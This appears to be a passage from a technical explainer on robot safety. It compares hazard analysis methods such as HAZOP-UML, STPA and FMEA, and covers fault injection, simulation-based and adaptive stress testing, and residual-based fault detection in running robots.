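In both cases the robot misjudges its charge, but only one of the errors leads directly to a fall. Using the lower end of the estimate makes the dangerous error rarer but leads to more refusals. A rating of "none" for a refusal may be too low, because a patient whom the robot won't help might try to stand alone. Elsewhere in the study, the analysts treat a patient's attempt to stand while the robot is badly positioned as a possible cause of a catastrophic fall.

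The analysts also applied guide words to the messages that pass between patient and robot, and to the robot's operating modes. For MIRAS, they considered 317 deviations from conditions and 676 from messages, and judged 134 and 163 of these, respectively, to be meaningful. This part of the work took less than half a month of one person's time. The analysis of operating modes added another 215 deviations but no new hazards.

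The HAZOP-UML analysis produced a final list of 16 hazards. An earlier workshop between a safety analyst and robot experts had found six of these and no others. One hazard, the patient falling because the robot upset their balance, appeared 98 times in the analysis tables. Another, the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency, appeared only once, so skipping that one line would have left it off the list.

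### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and of the feedback that comes back. The analyst then goes through every command and asks how it could be unsafe. Sulaman and colleagues give four possibilities, which could apply to the robot's command to lift as follows:

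| How the command is unsafe | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The controller does not give it when needed | The patient pushes up and gets no support |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The lift begins while the patient holds only one handle |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The lift begins before the patient's feet are in place |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The lift ends with the patient half standing |

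The last step of STPA is to find causes for each unsafe command. A controller acts on a process model, its stored description of whatever it controls. If the process model contains a false battery estimate, the robot is in an erroneous state, so analysts using STPA look for such states directly. Late and missing messages are other common causes.

A robot can reach a dangerous state even when every component works as designed. Suppose the designers make MIRAS stop moving whenever the patient's heart rate passes a limit, and the effort of standing up pushes it past that limit. The monitor and controller both work correctly, but the lift stops halfway. An FMEA row for the heart monitor would not cover this case, because it lists what happens when the monitor fails. An analyst using STPA would write a safety constraint to prevent it, for example that a health alarm during a lift must make the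 robot either finish the lift or lower the patient.

Guiochet has two reservations about using STPA for robots like this one. STPA represents the user as another controller, which he finds unclear when the user is leaning on the machine. It also focuses on chains of cause and effect, whereas HAZOP-UML is meant only to find hazards.

### Triggering conditions and the robot's surroundings

HAZOP-UML doesn't explicitly describe the surroundings either. Guiochet notes, for example, that the same scenario could have different consequences in a bright room and a dim one. The ISO 21448 procedure for cars addresses this kind of gap, and the same idea applies to other robots.

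A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes a functional insufficiency and so causes dangerous behaviour. A patient using the MIRAS robot starts the lift by exerting force on the handles. Suppose a seated patient leans on them to reach for a glass of water, and the robot begins to lift even though every part is working as built. The insufficiency is that the robot infers the patient's intention from force alone, and the triggering condition is that the patient leans on the handles for another reason.

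Analysts can look for triggering conditions in two ways. They can start with a known limit of a sensor or algorithm and ask which scenes would expose it, or start with a list of foreseeable scenes and ask which ones the design could not handle. If the resulting behaviour is too dangerous, they improve the design or restrict where and how people may use the robot, then check that the change worked.

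For MIRAS, the standard's division of scenarios might look like this:

| | Known | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not hazardous | The patient pushes on both handles to stand up | An odd grip that nobody considered but the robot copes with |
| Hazardous | The patient leans on the handles to reach a glass | Nobody can give an example |

The aim is to make the groups of known and unknown hazardous scenarios small enough, by changing the design to deal with the known ones and discovering the unknown ones.

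Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, object to methods that start from the robot's task. They found that the published analysis of MIRAS covered only hazards of its normal operation. The robot also has an automated mode, in which it drives itself from where it is parked to a seated patient. On the way it could encounter a loose rug, a trailing cable or a pet, none of which appears in a description of the standing-up task. They call such encounters non-mission interactions and think these may make up most of what an autonomous robot deals with.

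Guiochet's later list also includes obstruction of medical staff and collisions with people other than the patient, but it still has no entry for objects on the floor.

Dogramadzi and colleagues propose an environmental survey as a remedy. The analyst starts from the place where the robot will work and uses a separate set of guide words to consider how the robot might interact with anything there, including things its task doesn't involve. They developed the method through small trials at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in 2011 and 2012. They suggest that environmental hazards had received little attention because researchers tested personal robots in mock homes with most of the real dangers removed.

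A task description can also omit maintenance, even though many recorded accidents involve it. An analysis built on use cases covers maintenance only if somebody writes a use case for it.

### Broken parts or unsafe interactions?

Nancy Leveson developed STPA from the argument that most accidents in complex systems that rely on software start with unsafe interactions and inadequate control among components that each work as designed, rather than with a broken component (summarised in Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026, *Who Analyses the Analyser?*). On this view, FMEA and fault trees miss how most of these accidents start, because they follow chains of failures.

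Such accidents can happen, as the forklift death in Washington State shows. It is hard to say whether they make up the majority of robot accidents, because the accident collections have no figure for their share.

Part of the dispute is about what the word "fault" means. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, give the example of a mobile robot that kills someone because it has no function for stopping early when an obstacle is moving. No component has failed, but they add that this depends on whether a missing feature counts as a systematic fault. Under the 2004 definitions it can. Someone who accepts that can agree with Leveson about every accident and still say that each one began with a fault.

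Hazard analysis methods differ in what they prompt people to notice. Engineers have extended FMEA to software, where the "failure" is often just incorrect behaviour, so a good analyst could write "stops the lift at a bad moment" in the row for the heart monitor. STPA makes this more likely, because the analyst has to ask whether each stop command could come at the wrong time. FMEA has the advantage of ranking what it finds, and Sulaman and colleagues note that STPA has no equivalent step.

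Companies can use more than one hazard analysis method. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists fault trees, FMEA and STPA among the methods available for driverless cars. Waymo considers STPA important for complex systems and says it may be better at spotting dangerous interactions, whether they come from a failure or from a deficiency in the intended function. Waymo also developed its own hazard analysis for its driving software.

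### Comparisons on the same system

If Leveson is right about what component-based methods miss, STPA should find different kinds of hazards. Sulaman and colleagues tested this on a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher found 22 hazards using STPA, and another, who had not seen those results, found 21 using FMEA.

The comparison of STPA and FMEA reports 30 hazards, of which both methods found 13, STPA alone found 9 and FMEA alone found 8. However, its table matching the two lists leaves 11 STPA hazards without an FMEA match. The counts differ because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two narrower FMEA hazards. If each of those FMEA pairs counts as one hazard, the methods share 11 hazards, STPA alone found 11 and FMEA alone found 8.

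The types of hazard were similar, and software errors were common in all three groups. Two of the 11 hazards that only STPA found involved interactions between components, compared with none of the 8 that only FMEA found. That fits Leveson's argument, but two hazards are very little evidence. STPA differed more clearly from FMEA in giving more detailed causes. Each method had only one analyst, and the analysts' experience differed, so the differences in results could come from the analysts, the methods or both.

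Abdulkhaleq and Wagner avoided that problem by having 21 students use all three methods. Each group of seven worked on the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each system. The students wrote safety requirements, which are rules the software must follow to prevent a hazard.

| Method | Average share of the requirements found | Average share of the types of requirement found | Average time |
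| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first of these measures recall, but they calculate it from only the requirements that the students found with the three methods combined. The three shares add up to 100%, so unless no two methods found the same requirement, the total must count some requirements more than once. The measure is therefore closer to each method's share of the combined output than to a share of the requirements that exist. STPA also took longer, so its lead over FMEA shrinks to about 10% when measured per minute.

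*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function of a system could fail. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the standard aviation process on an aircraft's wheel brakes and found that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software and people. Leveson developed STPA, so she has an interest in that result. STPA seems the better single choice for a robot with a lot of software, but in the one study that compared two lists of hazards item by item, it missed 8 of 30.

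### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA is tedious, and researchers have tried using language models to do it. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to automatic emergency braking and to a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT was not reliable enough without human help, but with careful design it could outperform human experts.

Later results conflict. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report high accuracy on STPA tasks when tested against analyses by engineers and researchers. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to do assessments on their own and found weaknesses in both. The results may differ because completing parts of an analysis is probably easier than producing a whole one.

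*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) also cites a study in which 64% of the models' responses contained something useful, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. It also cites a test of four models on HAZOP, in which only 19% to 37% of their scenarios made sense. ChatGPT-4 is an old model, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

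Tetteh and colleagues built a newer tool that makes it harder for a model to skip cases. For every command in the control diagram, the tool creates four blank entries, one for each way the command could be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. Using the tool, models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. When the tool analysed its own design, a stronger pair of models recovered 18 of the 21 principles meant to guide its analyses, and a weaker pair recovered 12.

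The tool guarantees that nobody skips an entry, but nothing checks that the model's control diagram is complete. If the model leaves out the nurse who can also command the robot, there will be no entries to fill in for her commands.

Siddique worries most that engineers who start from a model's list may spend their time checking what is there and never look for what is missing. His estimate that checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort is a guess, and no one has directly tested his theory on safety engineers. He cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. He suggests that people do their own analysis first and then ask the model what they missed, which is easy to do whether or not his theory is right.

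### Is the list complete?

Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Dogramadzi and colleagues explain that a robot's working life and surroundings have no fixed limits, so there is no full set of hazards to check the list against. A method can cover all the logical types of hazard, such as a command that comes too late, but finding the actual events within each type still depends on the analyst's knowledge and intuition. Siddique adds that new kinds of failure often appear only through incidents, years after the design is final, and that companies tend to keep their incident records private.

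Published hazard lists have gaps too. In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) used guide words to look for ethical hazards in Ari, a humanoid robot that assists people at home. They covered only some of the guide words and functions, but still found hazards missing from the list in the British standard BS 8611. One was that a user might lose confidence in their own feelings because the robot keeps suggesting they are lonely.

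With two independent lists, we can roughly estimate how many hazards both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. In the collision-avoidance study, FMEA found 19 of the 30 distinct hazards, counting each matched pair once. STPA found 22, including 11 of FMEA's 19 (58%). If STPA also found 58% of all the hazards that exist, the total would be 22 ÷ 0.58, or about 38, and about eight would be on neither list.

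This estimate is probably too low. The calculation assumes that a hazard found with one method is no more likely than any other to be found with the second. In practice, some hazards are easier to find than others with either method. Both researchers also worked from the same description of the system, so anything it left out was likely to be missing from both lists.

Hazard analysis is harder for robots that take spoken or written instructions. *ARGOS* (2026) points out that most automated hazard analysis starts from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" and "lift". A household robot that accepts any request has no such list, because each new instruction can create a combination of action, object and person that the robot's designers never considered.

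One response is to repeat part of the analysis for every command. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, a language model checks each command before the robot acts. It analyzes the task alone, then adds the surroundings, then adds information about the user. At each level it checks for four categories of hazard, including physical and psychological ones, for a total of 12 checks. The prompt tells the model to flag anything unknown about the user rather than assume it is safe. This helps with new combinations, but the model can still overlook a hazard in any of the 12 checks.

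Designers must also decide what the robot should do in situations that nobody has analysed. In *Risk Structures*, Gleirscher (2019) notes that a risk model often labels some states safe and others dangerous, and leaves the rest unlabelled. Designers can permit the unlabelled states until someone finds a danger in them, or forbid them until someone shows that they are safe. Gleirscher permits them because forbidding them can be too restrictive. For MIRAS, forbidding them might mean driving only in surveyed rooms. A hazard missing from the analysis would then matter less, but staff would have to fetch the robot by hand everywhere else.

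## How do fault injection and simulation expose dangerous states?

In fault injection, testers deliberately put a fault into a robot or its simulation to see what happens. Hazard analysis can show that a false position estimate might send a vehicle into a walkway, but testers need to try the fault on a particular vehicle or its simulation to learn whether it would correct the estimate in time, stop, or hit someone. They mostly use simulation, because a simulated collision injures nobody and they can repeat it thousands of times.

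### The steps of an experiment

Testers start with a fault-free run, often called a golden run. For the warehouse vehicle that passes 0.4 metres from a marked walkway, they would simulate a normal trip down the aisle and record the vehicle's position, commands and distance from the walkway. One recording may not be enough, since runs can differ slightly. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports 50 golden runs of each driving scenario. None contained a hazard, so the researchers could reasonably attribute later hazards to the injected faults.

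The testers then choose the fault's type, place, onset and duration. For example, they might add a constant 0.5 metres to the position estimate, starting 12 seconds into the trip and lasting three seconds. Strictly speaking, this injects an error rather than a fault, because it changes the robot's internal state directly without specifying a cause. Jha and colleagues call both "faults" for simplicity.

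Whether a fault causes a crash can depend on when it begins. If a drone's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, fail at normal flying height, the open-source autopilot software ArduPilot can use GPS to fly the drone home. The software also switches to GPS if the sensors fail in the last two metres of a landing, but GPS measures altitude too imprecisely for manoeuvres that close to the ground, and the simulated drone crashes.

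Finally, the testers repeat the run with the fault and compare it with the golden run. The result usually falls into one of four groups:

| Outcome | What it might look like for the warehouse vehicle |
| --- | --- |
| Masked | The vehicle detects a wall reflector, corrects its estimate and stays on course |
| Detected | The software notices that two position sources disagree and stops the vehicle |
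| Task failure | The vehicle leaves its pallet in the wrong place, with nobody nearby |
| Hazard | The vehicle crosses the line while someone is standing there |

These groups can overlap. ArduPilot detected the sensor failure, and its response caused the crash. Testers therefore need to keep recording after an alarm. They also have to decide in advance what counts as a hazard, and they usually define it by a distance.

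### Sensor faults in a simulated arm

In *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications*, Ma, Patel and colleagues (2025) automated these steps for a simulated seven-joint arm that welds or drills near a person's hands. For each run, the software randomly places the workpiece, the points to drill or the line to weld, and the two hands. It then corrupts the position reading from one joint with either a bias, which shifts the reading, or noise, which makes it fluctuate. It picks the joint and the fault's size, start time and duration at random. If the welding or drilling tool comes within 0.2 metres of the centre of a hand, the software labels that moment a safety violation.

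The researchers ran 100 trials of each task, half with bias and half with noise.

| Fault | Task | Time samples recorded | Samples with a fault | Samples with a safety violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | Welding | 107,138 | 13,301 | 1,402 |
| Bias | Drilling | 102,682 | 13,564 | 1,092 |
| Noise | Welding | 86,705 | 14,187 | 0 |
| Noise | Drilling | 86,415 | 12,690 | 0 |

A biased sensor reading often made the arm accelerate unexpectedly towards the hands. A noisy reading from the same sensors typically prevented the path-planning software from producing a path until the noise stopped, so the arm paused or skipped a step such as drilling a hole. Noise therefore mostly led to task failures, while bias sometimes led to hazards.

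The table counts moments rather than runs, so the 1,402 violations in welding could come from most of the 50 biased runs or from a few in which the arm stayed near a hand for a long time. The total therefore doesn't show how likely a biased sensor is to endanger someone. The label also depends only on the distance from the tool to the hands, so the robot's elbow joint hitting the person's head would not count as a violation.

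In one welding run, several samples passed between the false reading and the arm's sudden acceleration, and the collision came later still. This delay gives a monitor that detects the false reading some time to stop the arm.

### Using hazard analysis to choose the faults

While an arm with seven joint sensors has few places to inject a fault, the software of a complete robot has thousands, and most of them have little to do with safety. Alemzadeh, who led the study of surgical-robot reports described earlier, worked with Leveson and others on a way to narrow down where to inject faults. In *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015), they first applied STPA to RAVEN II, an open-source research robot for remote surgery.

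The analysis identified unsafe commands and their possible causes. One unsafe command was to move the motors while the control software and the separate safety controller had conflicting information about whether the robot had stopped. A faulty USB connection was a possible cause. For each cause, the researchers identified a software function, a variable inside it and a condition that should trigger the injection. This gave them 45 injection scenarios in 25 places in the software.

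The researchers then ran 2,146 injections on the physical robot while it replayed a recorded surgical movement. Most either had no visible effect or crashed the system before it could log any effect. The totals combine these two outcomes, though only the first is reassuring. The researchers made 368 injections for the scenarios that did have a visible effect, and recorded the robot's behaviour by hand.

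In nine of the 23 scenarios that corrupted the surgeon's inputs or the control calculations, the robot detected the problem and made an emergency stop. Three had no effect, four left the robot stuck but harmless, and six caused unintended movement, a collision or broken cables. These add up to 22, and the study does not account for the other scenario. In 17 further scenarios, communication faults made the robot unresponsive or prevented it from starting. The researchers also counted this as a hazard, because a surgeon may be halfway through an operation.

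In the most violent case, the researchers replaced the commands to the joint motors with a constant value. Both arms jumped and their cables broke. Each cable took almost an hour to repair, so they repeated the most destructive injections only a few times.

The experiments also showed that the safety controller in the tested version of RAVEN did not monitor the motors and brakes, although the original specification required it to. An analyst who relied on the specification would have wrongly assumed that this monitoring was in place.

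Fault injection can itself disturb the robot. The researchers first injected faults with a debugger, which briefly paused the software to change a variable. RAVEN's control loop must finish its calculations every millisecond, and the pauses alone made the instruments vibrate and move. For that part of the software, they built the faults into the code before running it. Otherwise they could have mistaken the debugger's effect for the fault's.

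### Why random injection wastes runs

Jha and colleagues tested two driverless-car systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, in simulation. They began with random faults. In 2,400 runs of the NVIDIA system, they flipped one or two bits in the results of calculations on the graphics processor. About 1.9% of these faults silently changed the commands for steering, throttle or brakes, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang. In total, about 5,000 random injections over several weeks, including these, produced no hazards.

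A brief error often causes no harm because the software recalculates everything many times a second, so new sensor data soon replace a wrong value. The software also combines readings from several sensors, so correct readings can outweigh a faulty one, and it smooths its commands before they reach the wheels. Most moments of a drive are also too safe for one brief error to cause harm.

In one simulated example, the car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second on a motorway. Its safety margin is the distance it can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop:

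*δ* = *d*<sub>safe</sub> − *d*<sub>stop</sub>

At first the autonomous car's margin, *δ*, is 20 metres. Another car then changes lanes in front of it and cuts the margin to 2 metres. If a fault raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, *δ* falls below zero and the autonomous car can no longer avoid a crash by braking. The same fault a few seconds earlier would probably have been harmless.

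Jha and colleagues therefore searched for critical faults, which make *δ* zero or less when it would otherwise be positive. They predicted the effect of each fault with a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows that represent how each variable affects the probable values of others. The arrows followed the flow of data through the car's software. They estimated the strength of each connection from simulated runs, some fault-free and some with random faults.

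To evaluate a fault, they took one frame of a golden run and fixed the affected variable at its faulty value. They also removed the arrows leading into that variable, because the fault now determined its value. The network then predicted the car's motion one step later, and they used this prediction to calculate the new stopping distance. This method is fast because it doesn't require another simulated drive.

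The researchers' list had 41 types of fault, such as maximum throttle or a disappearing obstacle. Trying each one at every frame of a 2,400-frame scenario would take 98,400 runs, or 615 days at nine minutes per run. In less than four hours, the network picked out 561 faults as critical across three scenarios. When the researchers injected these into the simulator, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, and 95% of those hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian.

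The paper reports a 3,690-fold speed-up by comparing the four hours with the 615 days, but this leaves out the 54 hours spent simulating the 561 chosen faults. Including that time reduces the speed-up to about 250-fold, or about 760-fold if the exhaustive search also has to cover all three scenarios.

The 460 hazards came from only 68 of the 7,200 frames. Typical critical moments were when the software first registered a pedestrian and when the car began to brake. If these 460 were the only hazards on the list, picking faults from it at random would produce one about every 640 runs, or every four days. The random experiments did worse, probably because many of them used milder faults such as bit flips.

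Nobody ran the faults that the network rejected, so the number of critical faults it missed is unknown. Because the network predicts only one step ahead, it could easily miss an error that builds up slowly. Longer faults can also be dangerous. When the researchers held Apollo's throttle command at maximum for 30 consecutive frames near the end of a run, the car did not have enough time to compensate.

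### Malformed messages

The driving experiments mostly used wrong but plausible values. For quantities with no fixed limits, such as speed, Jha and colleagues only doubled or halved the true value, because the software might detect anything more extreme as an error. Robustness testing uses extreme and invalid values to find out whether the software detects them.

*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes five years of such tests on 17 robots and software systems, including humanoids, industrial arms and uncrewed vehicles. The team's tool intercepts messages between components while the robot runs and replaces one or more fields with troublesome values from a list, leaving the rest of the message unchanged. These values include infinity and "not a number" (NaN), which a computer returns for an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero.

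A robot's components depend on continuous feedback, so a single bad message sent to an idle component may have no effect. Of 133 bugs that researchers could classify by the messages needed to trigger them, 74 appeared only if particular messages came before or after the bad one. One vehicle exceeded its speed limit only in reverse, because its software compared a negative speed with a positive limit.

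Another robot compared its current speed with the limit and slowed down if the speed was higher. When the tool replaced the speed with NaN, the comparison was false, as any greater-than comparison with NaN is, so the robot kept accelerating. The software did not crash or report an error, so a test that looked only for crashes would have missed the problem.

For this reason, the tool also checks safety invariants, which are conditions that must hold whatever the input. For example, the robot must not move while its emergency stop is engaged. Crashes and hangs revealed about 69% of the bugs overall, but many of the systems had no written safety rules to check. In one system that did, 64% of the bugs broke a safety rule without causing a crash or hang.

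Most of the bugs were easy to trigger. One bad value in one field was enough for 42% of them, and another 22% needed several bad fields in one message. They would also have been fairly easy to prevent. Checks on individual values, such as rejecting NaN, would have stopped 58 bugs, and checks that related values agree would have stopped 40. Only 14 would have passed both kinds of check.

### Searching for likely accidents

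The behaviour of people and objects around a robot can also put it in danger, even when the robot has no fault. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely accident that such behaviour could cause. Simulating random behaviour until something goes wrong does not work well because accidents are too rare. Making the surroundings as hostile as possible produces accidents that no robot could avoid, such as when an oncoming car swerves at the last moment.

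Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for likely failures with a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. At each time step *t*, the simulation is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, and the program chooses a disturbance *x<sub>t</sub>*, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of speed. A probability model gives the likelihood *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*) of each disturbance. Among runs that end in the set of failure states *E*, the program looks for the one with the largest product of these likelihoods.

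The reward has three parts:

- If the run ends in a failure, the program receives a fixed reward *R<sub>E</sub>*.
- If it ends without one, the program receives −*d*, where *d* measures how far the run was from a failure. A near miss therefore scores better than a wide one, which guides the search.
- At every other step, the program receives log *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*).

Adding the logarithms of probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the highest total is the most likely one. For example, suppose a pedestrian could end up in front of a car through one sudden lurch with probability 0.001, or through three mild changes of pace with probability 0.2 each. The natural logarithms total about −6.9 for the lurch and −4.8 for the mild changes, so the program selects the mild changes, which are eight times as likely.

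Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a collision and tells them to climb or descend. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond, so one began its climb from below the other. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble, so the 18% is not an accident rate. The search may also have missed possible collisions in the other 82 encounters, so they don't prove that the system is safe.

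In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues adapted the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The program controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors, and it found collisions in all three scenarios they tried. In one, the pedestrian walked into the road at a nearly constant pace and the car hit them. The driving software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb, so it had too little time to brake. The researchers already knew about this weakness, so finding it was a check on the method.

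In the other two scenarios, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian, who had moved towards the car. A designer can't tell from such results what to fix. The researchers suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but this requires a formal definition of blame for each kind of traffic situation.

The paper also compares two search methods. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network, needed far fewer simulation steps than a tree search in two scenarios, for example 800,000 instead of 491 million. The paper claims that it needed less than 1% as many steps in every scenario, but in the one with the ignored pedestrian it needed about 43% as many.

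Which accident counts as "most likely" also depends on the probability model. The crosswalk model assumes that, on average, pedestrians keep walking at the same speed whatever the car does. If real pedestrians hesitate when they see a car coming, the search could rank the wrong accident first. The search also returns only examples of failures, so testers need other methods, such as importance sampling, to estimate the failure rate.

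Later work has applied automated searches to more realistic systems. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) extends the method to detailed simulators. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation based Testing* (2025) describes a different search tool, first made for drones, that generates difficult obstacle courses for ANYmal, a four-legged industrial inspection robot. The tool found failures that manual testing often misses.

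### Does simulation find real faults?

These methods are of limited use if the simulator behaves differently from the real world. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a report from a research workshop, says this gap partly explains why faults still appear in the field after extensive simulation, and why some faults found in simulation are unlikely to occur in the field. It calls field testing the gold standard. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020) found that developers used simulation extensively but still relied mainly on field testing to check robots.

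One way to measure what simulation misses is to check whether a simulator could have revealed bugs that developers have already fixed. In *Can Robot Navigation Bugs be Found in Simulation?* (2017), Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues did this for 33 bugs in the navigation software of Mana, an experimental robot for rough ground. Only one bug, which involved mechanical vibration that the simulator left out, needed a highly realistic simulation.

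Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, examined 228 bug fixes in ArduPilot. They found that most of the bugs were practical to reproduce in simulation, although they had expected the opposite. Most did not depend on the environment, on special hardware or on several events happening at once. Ten appeared only on particular physical hardware, including one that affected a status light during calibration.

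Many of the ArduPilot bugs needed a particular configuration or type of input. Tests can therefore miss a bug even in a simulator realistic enough to show it, if they never use the setting that triggers it. Something similar may have happened with the ExoMars lander, which crashed in 2016 at a cost of about $350 million. Its software calculated that it was on the ground when it was still several kilometres above Mars. Investigators later recreated the conditions in simulation, and the simulated lander crashed too.

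These results probably overstate how well simulation exposes bugs, because the researchers already knew what each bug was, whereas a tester has to find it among countless possible settings. The samples also contain only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed. Later work still relies on these findings. *RoboDx* (2026) cites studies of ArduPilot and of navigation software as evidence that most such bugs can be reproduced in simulation. It uses fault injection for a different purpose, planting known faults in navigation software to check whether a repair has removed them.

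A team at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS compared simulation with field trials of Oz, a farm robot that removes weeds. According to the laboratory's *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, the simplified simulation reproduced most of the failures seen in the field. It also revealed a previously unknown failure, which the manufacturer confirmed. But Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues (2020), who report the experiment in full, warn that simulation can also produce failures that would not happen in the real world. Engineers can lose time on these failures, or weaken a robot's performance to fix problems that occur only in simulation.

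Simulation can also reveal dangers that bug records understate. *A study on software bugs in unmanned aircraft systems* examined reported bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, another drone autopilot. Mishandled sensor readings were the leading cause of crashes due to bugs. When the researchers simulated these sensor bugs, they found them to be more frequent and more damaging than the records had suggested.

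Simulators learned from recorded data might narrow the gap for ordinary operation. They are less likely to help with dangerous states, because recordings contain few such states and the simulator has to extrapolate. *Software Engineering for Robotics* describes a similar problem with robots for space and disaster areas, where developers have little real data to check a simulator against.

Even in a good simulator, a fault may take several runs to appear. *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation* points out that the same robot, given the same world and mission, can pass a test once and fail it the next time, because small differences in timing change what the software does. Suppose a fault causes a collision in 20% of otherwise identical runs. Ten runs would all miss it about 11% of the time. Testers would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the collision at least once, and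 they would have to repeat those runs for every scene they want to check.

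## How does a running robot detect and locate a broken part?

When a part breaks in service, a runtime monitor (a component that checks the robot's state or behaviour during operation) has to infer the fault from sensor readings and commands. In a fault-injection test, by contrast, the tester already knows which part is faulty and when the fault began. Detection shows that something is wrong, isolation finds the faulty part, and identification determines the kind of fault and its size. *Fault Diagnosis in Robot Task Execution* (Banerjee and Chernova) also includes the fault's possible consequences in identification.

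Detecting a fault is enough to stop a robot, but isolating the fault matters if the robot needs to keep working without the faulty part or a technician needs to know what to replace.

### Residuals and thresholds

Suppose a warehouse vehicle has two driven wheels half a metre apart. Each wheel has its own motor and encoder, a sensor that measures the wheel's rotation. A gyroscope measures how fast the vehicle turns. The vehicle is driving straight at 1 metre per second when the left encoder sticks. The left wheel keeps turning, but its reported speed drops to zero.

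The monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict each reading. From the voltage on the left motor, it predicts a wheel speed of 1.0 metres per second. The residual is the measured value minus the predicted one:

*r* = 0 − 1.0 = −1.0 metres per second

Residuals are rarely zero even on a healthy robot, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. Suppose this one normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second. Dividing the residual by that figure gives a scaled residual of −20. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a threshold of 3.29 standard deviations either side of zero detects the stuck encoder immediately and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of checks when the robot is healthy.

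When several readings arrive together, the monitor can combine their residuals into one number. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe how to do this with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the robot's state from a motion model and sensor readings while tracking its own uncertainty. The combined number is

NIS = *z*<sup>T</sup>*S*<sup>−1</sup>*z*

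where *z* is the list of residuals and *S* is their expected covariance, which includes both the sensor noise and the uncertainty of the prediction. (NIS stands for normalized innovation squared, "innovation" being another word for this kind of residual.) If the model is correct, the NIS follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per reading. For a single reading it is just the square of the scaled residual, so the stuck encoder scores 400 against a 0.1% threshold of 10.8. For three readings the threshold is 16.3.

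Smaller faults take longer to detect. If the encoder missed only 5% of its counts, the residual would be −0.05 metres per second, which is one standard deviation and looks like ordinary noise. Averaging 20 readings over two seconds would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.011, so the same residual would be 4.5 standard deviations. By then, a vehicle that relied on its encoders for direction would have a heading error of about 11 degrees. Averaging reduces only random errors, so it would not remove a constant error caused by a slightly wrong tyre diameter in the model.

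A sensor that drifts slowly can also pull a Kalman filter's estimate away from the true value. Each reading differs so little from the prediction that the filter accepts it and shifts its estimate, so the next prediction includes the error. Gammelli and colleagues suggest tracking a moving average of the NIS for each sensor, which can expose gradual deterioration. They also suggest adding the sensor's bias to the quantities the filter estimates. The filter can then estimate the size of the fault as well, provided that another sensor lets it distinguish bias from real motion.

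A residual can be large even when no part is broken. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second receives a radar measurement 30 milliseconds late. If its software treats the measurement as new, the car's position will appear to be off by 0.6 metres, although the radar is healthy.

### Isolating the faulty part

The left encoder's residual cannot show whether the encoder or the motor is at fault. If the left motor jammed, the wheel would stop, the encoder would correctly report zero, and the residual would again be −1.0 metres per second.

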